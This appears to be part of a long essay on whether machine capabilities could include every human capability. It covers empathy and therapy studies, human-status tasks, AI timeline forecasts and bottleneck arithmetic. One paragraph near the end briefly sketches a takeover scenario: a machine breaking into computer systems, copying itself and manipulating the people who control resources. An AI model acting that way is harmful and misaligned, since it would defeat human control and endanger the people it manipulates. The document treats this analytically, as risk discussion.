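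In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants read AI-generated replies to their own emotional situations. When the researchers attributed a reply to a person, participants found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. They also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that its author had used AI.

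In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the studies with 272 people and a different model. The label made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. It clearly affected how much the writer seemed to share participants' feelings and want to help, but had no statistically significant effect on how well the writer seemed to understand them.

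When people can choose whether a human or an AI comforts them, they more often choose the human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants imagined themselves in various situations and picked a human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they picked higher than the human replies they picked.

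The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. On a seven-point scale for empathy, its replies scored 0.83 points higher than those of undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.18 higher than those of writers chosen for their skill, some of them crisis responders. So AI seems to be about as good as skilled people at comforting someone in writing, at least in a single message.

### Treating someone

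Therapy lasts longer than a single message and has a clearer measure of success. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and their symptoms of anxiety by 31%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The trial compared the chatbot with waiting, so it can't show whether a human therapist would have helped more. The researchers warned that such chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis unless a clinician oversees them.

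Other evidence is more mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools earlier trials and finds a modest benefit for depression but no detectable benefit for anxiety. In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) describes researchers who scored AI sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. They found that the chatbots showed remarkable empathy but had trouble adapting their techniques to individual users.

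A trial published in October 2026 separated what the AI wrote from what people believed about it. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course. In four of the trial's six groups, participants also received written feedback:

| | Told that a human wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
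|---|---|---|
| **A human wrote it** | True | False |
| **An AI wrote it** | False | True |

Participants' symptoms fell from about 40 to the high 20s on a 68-point scale. Neither the real author of the feedback nor the supposed one made a detectable difference, although most participants had expected human feedback to be more credible.

The trial doesn't show that the AI was as good as the therapists. People with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse off on average, and the true difference could plausibly range from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. That range includes disadvantages larger than 3.3 points, the most that Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance they could dismiss. People who took the course without any feedback also did about as well, so feedback of either kind may have made little difference. A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out, though none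 needed changing.

### Trust and leadership

Hardly anyone has tested the social skills that take years to show. In ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School cites customers who have trusted the same salesperson for ten years. Others mention settling conflicts and motivating people. These informed opinions about what will be hard for AI don't come from tests.

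Today's models are far too new for anyone to have tested them over ten years. In the persuasion experiments, researchers followed up with participants for up to ten months, but they were measuring the effect of short conversations, not of a relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to their audience, and that the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows and trusts.

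Leadership would be easier to test than a ten-year friendship. Researchers could randomly assign teams to human or AI managers with the same authority, and after a year compare what the teams had achieved and how many people had left. If the AI's teams did worse, its decisions might have been bad, or people might have ignored good decisions because a machine had made them. Giving some teams a human manager who secretly passed on the AI's decisions would help distinguish between these explanations, though the deception would need ethical review.

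### Does the machine lack an ability or a status?

In Rubin and colleagues' studies, an AI wrote all the replies, but readers rated them lower when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, so worse writing can't explain the lower ratings. The AI could write a comforting reply, but it could not give readers a reply from a human, which they valued more.

The label seems to matter less for arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which messages about public policy moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly all readers believed the label they saw, but it didn't significantly change how far their views moved. An argument for a policy is equally good whoever makes it, whereas "I'm so sorry" means less if nobody is sorry.

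If readers are right that a machine doesn't care about them, their view isn't simply prejudice, because the machine lacks something other than skill with words. But readers' attitudes can't settle what it lacks. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child recognises it as genuine, and that attitudes to AI may change. Someone could learn to enjoy a machine's sympathy even if nobody was sympathising with them.

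### Three kinds of human-status task

A human-status task counts as done only if a human does it. Such tasks are the strongest exception to the inclusion claim in principle, because no improvement in a machine's skills would be enough. They depend on being human for different reasons:

- Law or custom reserves some for people, such as serving on a jury, testifying under oath or being a priest.
- Others depend on being a particular person, such as looking after you as your mother or keeping a promise you made yourself.
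- Some may depend on having feelings, such as grieving with someone.

People can change laws and customs, so a parliament could let machines serve on juries without any engineer improving the machines. English law kept women off ordinary juries until 1919, then admitted them without any change in their ability to weigh evidence. Such rules can exclude many humans too. The Catholic Church ordains only baptised men and holds that it has no authority to ordain women, so believers may not regard every such rule as open to change.

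Some tasks require being a particular person, and no law could change that. Suppose Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport herself. Her sister could drive him instead, but neither she nor a machine could keep Ann's promise, so this limit isn't specific to machines. If such tasks count as capabilities, nobody has every capability that someone else has, not even an identical twin. A more useful description of the capability is "keep the promises you make", which a machine that can make promises could do.

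Researchers already build models of particular people and, according to *Who are you?*, mostly judge them by whether their survey answers or choices match the real person's. A model of your mother could give all her answers and still not be the person who brought you up.

Tasks that depend on feelings are harder to classify. Two brothers who lose their father can grieve with each other. A machine with no feelings can't do this, however well it talks, and nobody knows whether a machine could have feelings. If some machines could, they might be able to grieve with people too. Otherwise, grieving with someone would be a human capability that machines could never match, provided it is a capability at all.

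### What Mary learns when she sees red

A 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson bears on whether having experiences gives people abilities. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

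The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red, but doesn't learn a new fact.

This reply makes it harder to dismiss experience as irrelevant to the inclusion claim. If knowing what grief is like consists of abilities, a machine that has never felt anything might lack capabilities that people have. If Jackson's original argument was right, the machine would instead lack a piece of knowledge, which would matter to the claim only if it affected what the machine could do.

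But Lewis thought there were other possible ways to get these abilities besides experience. Brain surgery could in principle give them to Mary while she was still in her room. Machines already have some of them in a practical sense. A program with a camera can recognise red, store the exact shade, and work out whether it is closer to orange or purple.

The philosopher Earl Conee objected that someone with no visual imagination would still know what red looks like while staring at a tomato. If Conee is right, knowing what an experience is like isn't the same as having Lewis's abilities, so a machine could have all of them and still not know what red is like.

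One human capability that machines may be unable to match is deliberately recalling how a loss felt and, for a moment, feeling some of it again. Many people can do this reliably when they try, so it fits the definition of a capability better than enjoying a soup does. A machine without experiences couldn't do it, even if it could describe the feeling perfectly.

### Should human-status tasks count?

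One response is to exclude these tasks, as the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence does with being accepted as a jury member. This keeps the question about machines, since otherwise a change in jury law would count as progress in AI.

Critics can answer that excluding tasks where being human is an advantage makes it true by definition that machine capabilities could include every human capability. Whenever a machine fails at something, defenders of the claim can say that being human was an advantage there. Patients may prefer human nurses, and customers may prefer human salespeople. If every such preference excludes a task, few social tasks will be left to test.

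A narrower rule avoids most of this problem. It excludes a task only if an agent that did exactly what a successful human does, in the same circumstances, would still fail because of who or what it was. This rule excludes serving on a jury, but not hanging up a dress shirt or working out why two colleagues have fallen out. Machines could fail at tasks the rule doesn't exclude, so the claim that they could match every human capability isn't true by definition.

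Another approach is to describe each task by its effect, let machines attempt that, and see what is left over.

| Task | Effect a machine could aim for | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Serve on a jury | Verdicts as fair and accurate as a jury's | Fellow citizens made the decision |
| Keep Ann's promise to Ben | Ben catches his flight | Ann kept her word |
| Comfort a friend | The friend sleeps better for the next month | Someone cared enough to come |
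| Grieve with a brother | The brother feels less alone | Someone else misses the same father |

This shows how much of each task a machine could do. However, the description has to include whether people know they are dealing with a machine. A machine that posed as a person might comfort someone only until they found out, so a fair test would tell them from the start. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments knew which replies came from an AI and still found them more comforting than the human ones. Machines can therefore already comfort people who know what they are, at least with a single written message about an imagined situation. We don't know whether they could do so over years of friendship.

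In each row, the remaining requirement is about who acted, so nothing the machine does can meet it. The grieving brother may want not only to feel less alone but also for somebody else to miss his father. A machine could lie to make him believe that somebody does, but it couldn't make the belief true. If we also counted the truth of the belief as part of the effect, we would bring back the original requirement.

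If H includes human-status tasks, the inclusion claim has exceptions that better engineering alone can't remove. Stating these exceptions is more honest than hiding them in a definition. The claim would then be that machines could do everything humans can, except tasks defined partly by who does them or what that person feels. That version could still be false, for example if no machine could ever lead a team as well as a good human manager, even when the team would follow either one.

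## When might the last gaps close, and does it matter whether they all do?

Even forecasters who set human-status tasks aside disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do everything else. Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded.

### Nearly the same question, 69 years apart

In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116, even though the two questions were worded almost identically.

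The order of the two dates is as odd as the size of the gap between them. According to the essay *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation, such as surgery, would count as one complicated task. A machine that could do every task could then do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but researchers put it later in all three surveys.

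| Survey | Even odds of doing every task | Even odds of doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The survey team assigned people to the two questions at random, so both groups should have held similar views about AI. The difference probably comes from the questions. Only people given the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People given the occupation question first had to estimate dates for four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

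The survey team also suggested that the word "occupation" made people think of physical work. This can't be the whole explanation, because when respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77.

The task forecasts don't fit together either. Grace and colleagues also asked about solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing this within 27 years, but an even chance of doing every task within only 24. Doing every task includes solving these problems, so it can't happen sooner. People who read "every task" apparently didn't think through the hardest things it includes. Claude, guided by Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, only three years after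 the survey.

The wording of the question also changes the forecast. Half the researchers named the years by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 survey answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them makes sense if both questions were imperfect ways of asking about the same event. But if people had a different event in mind when asked about occupations, 2073 is not a forecast for either event.

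Researchers also disagree widely, which a single date doesn't show. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. For automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100, their answers clustered near zero and near certainty, so very few researchers held a view close to the average.

The team ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote the following year, describes those results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers came before most of the progress that forecasters have since had to consider, so they are now mainly useful as evidence about question wording.

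### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasters have since tried to define their milestones more precisely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
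- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system could meet this definition and still fail at one in ten of the useful tasks in every office job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

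The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This, one of their two milestones, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

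Their second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at "virtually all tasks", and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so the milestone doesn't seem to require manual skill.

The biggest influence on these forecasts was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

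Several of Lifland and colleagues' methods extend recent trends and date the superhuman researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the exact month matters much less than the direction of the change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

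That month, Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for "superhuman AI" from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

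| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beats most professionals at 90% of useful non-physical tasks | 2050, if the panel agrees by 2100 that it has happened | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beats top experts at "virtually all tasks" | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Apparently not |
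| Sentinel | "Superhuman AI" | About 2028 | Unclear |
| Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Unclear |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | Apparently |

None of these is a forecast that machines will gain every human capability. "Virtually all" allows for exceptions, and machines could match experts in every field without being able to do things that nobody is an expert in, such as keeping up with a family's private jokes. Even full automation, if it means automating jobs, covers only what people do for pay.

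The differences in wording explain only some of the disagreement. Erdil and Patel could both be right if machines match every expert by 2030 but take another decade to learn plumbing and nursing. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Lifland and colleagues both forecast mainly white-collar work, and their dates are about twenty years apart.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists about AI. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

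Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

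However, people who underestimated how quickly software would improve might not be making the same mistake about robots. A run of underestimates also doesn't show how far to move the forecast date for the very last task, since nobody has ever seen machines master the last task left to humans.

### Will the last gaps close together or one by one?

Machines might lack many capabilities for the same reason. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories will have trouble learning how a new office works, following a long project and remembering what a friend said months ago. A general method for learning from experience could close all these gaps at about the same time. AI that did research better than people might also solve several unrelated problems in quick succession.

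Alternatively, each remaining gap could have its own cause. Finding a key in a pocket may require better touch sensors, while recognising that a patient is getting worse may require recordings that no hospital has made. Solving one problem would then do little for the other. If engineers started with the easiest and most valuable tasks, the last gaps to close would be in tasks that are rare, difficult and unprofitable.

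An older survey fits this second picture. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks people were then paid to do could feasibly be automated, and when. The median answers were 21.5% at the time and 60% in ten years, with even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. The share that could not be automated would fall from 10% to 1% between years 25 and 50. If it kept falling tenfold every 25 years, it would be 0.1% after 75 years and 0.01% after 100, but never zero.

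The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this choice in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into small tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, which rises as technology improves. The outcome depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and no tasks remain that only people can do. Suppose the hardest human task is a million times as complex as the hardest one machines can do today, and the complexity machines can handle doubles every year. They would reach the limit in about 20 years, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once this happens, because machines can then replace people in every task.

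If task complexity has no limit, some tasks will always remain above the machines' level, though their share can become tiny. Suppose the share of tasks more complex than x is 1/√x, and the machines start at x = 1 and their level again doubles every year. After 10 years machines could do everything except 3% of tasks, and after 20 years everything except 0.1%. Wages might keep rising forever if automation were slow enough. They could also fall long before full automation if machines took over tasks faster than the economy built up the capital that makes the remaining human work productive.

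A brain is finite and a person has limited time, so the complexity of what one person can do probably has a limit. The case for a limit is weaker for groups, since they can keep adding members and inventing new kinds of work. But even if the limit were very high, full automation would still come eventually in the model, as long as the machines' level kept growing at a steady rate.

For the inclusion claim, the model's main weakness is that it ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty. Real machines have uneven abilities, and one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could hang up a dress shirt. So the hardest tasks for machines may not be the most complex ones, and a limit on complexity wouldn't guarantee that the last gaps close soon after the others. A mixture of the two pictures seems likely, in which large groups of gaps close together and a few remain.

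### What could happen before the last gap closes?

Suppose machines could do everything people can except tie shoelaces and tell good jokes. The inclusion claim would still be false, but that would hardly matter to someone who had lost a job to a machine. Most of the effects that people hope for or fear from advanced AI depend on particular capabilities, which machines could have while people were still better at something else.

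One reason is that a great strength can make up for a weakness. Chess programs probably made up for poorer judgment of positions by examining far more moves than people could. Researchers rely on good judgment to choose which experiments to run. A machine with worse judgment might do just as well by trying a thousand ideas at once and keeping the few that worked, if the experiments were cheap and the results easy to check.

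Machines are already speeding up research without being able to do all of it. METR's estimate suggests that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, while in October OpenAI's agents could complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. These figures come from different companies, but they fit the view that acceleration starts well before machines can replace researchers. Lifland and colleagues want to pause or slow AI development before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher, and such a system might still be unable to do some physical tasks, such as making a bed.

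The economy could also change enormously while people still had jobs that machines couldn't do. If machines took over 80% of jobs, the other 20% would be exceptions to the inclusion claim, but the disruption would still be huge. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute seem to agree. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of electricity. Yet the median expert gave only about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that the panel would recognise artificial general intelligence by 2039.

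The same reasoning applies to machines taking power from people. A machine that could break into computer systems, copy itself and manipulate the people who control important resources might be dangerous even if it couldn't comfort a friend or write a good sonnet. A missing capability is reassuring only if the machine would need it to take power and couldn't use another capability instead.

But a weakness can matter more when someone tries to exploit it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, which the program failed to detect. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for flaws. People defending themselves against a dangerous machine might find a similar weakness, but they couldn't count on finding it in time.

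Some effects might also not occur even if machines had every human capability. One machine that was only as good as a single researcher, and cost as much, would speed up research no more than hiring one more person. The large effects would come from running many copies, or from things machines already do far better than people, such as remembering a whole library.

### When one slow step holds up everything else

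Machines' strengths can't always make up for their weaknesses, because a step that still needs a person can limit the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and machines learn to do 95 days' worth of the work. If they do it ten times as fast as people, their part takes 9.5 days. The human part still takes five, so the project takes 14.5 days, only about seven times as fast as before.

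If the machines worked instantly, the project would still take five days. So when 5% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole process, h is the share of the original time that stays at human speed, and m is how many times faster machines do the rest.

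| Share that stays at human speed | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The last few tasks matter more as machines get faster at everything else. If machines are ten times as fast as people, automating the last 5% of the work raises the overall speed-up only from 6.9 to 10. If they are a hundred times as fast, it raises the speed-up from 16.8 to 100.

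This is the best reason to care whether any gaps remain. It also means a rare or dull task could matter more than an impressive one. If the law required a doctor to sign every prescription, signing would be a human-status task, and it could hold up a hospital in which machines did everything else instantly.

Even if research could go at most 20 times as fast, it could still get through a century's work in five years. So the bottleneck argument counts against unlimited acceleration much more than against very large changes.

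The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody changes how the work is done. But the human steps could be done while machines did the others, or be shared among more people. If the last five days were spent checking 500 separate documents, five people could finish in one day. Adding people doesn't speed up every step, though, and some steps are slow for reasons that have nothing to do with who does them, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

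AI research has steps of this kind too, because computers need time to run experiments. Making researchers 1.7 times as productive would therefore normally speed up progress by a smaller factor. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speedup in progress a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity.

Companies also have a strong incentive to automate whichever step is holding them up. When machines write code faster than people can check it, checking becomes the slow step. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which lets AI agents review, correct and approve changes to code. The product removes the bottleneck only if its reviews are good enough. Otherwise people spend the time they saved fixing mistakes later.

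People can sometimes eliminate a human step instead of teaching a machine to do it. A robot that can't find a key in a pocket can't let itself into a house with an ordinary lock, but it can if the owner installs an electronic one. The robot still couldn't find the key, but it would no longer need to.
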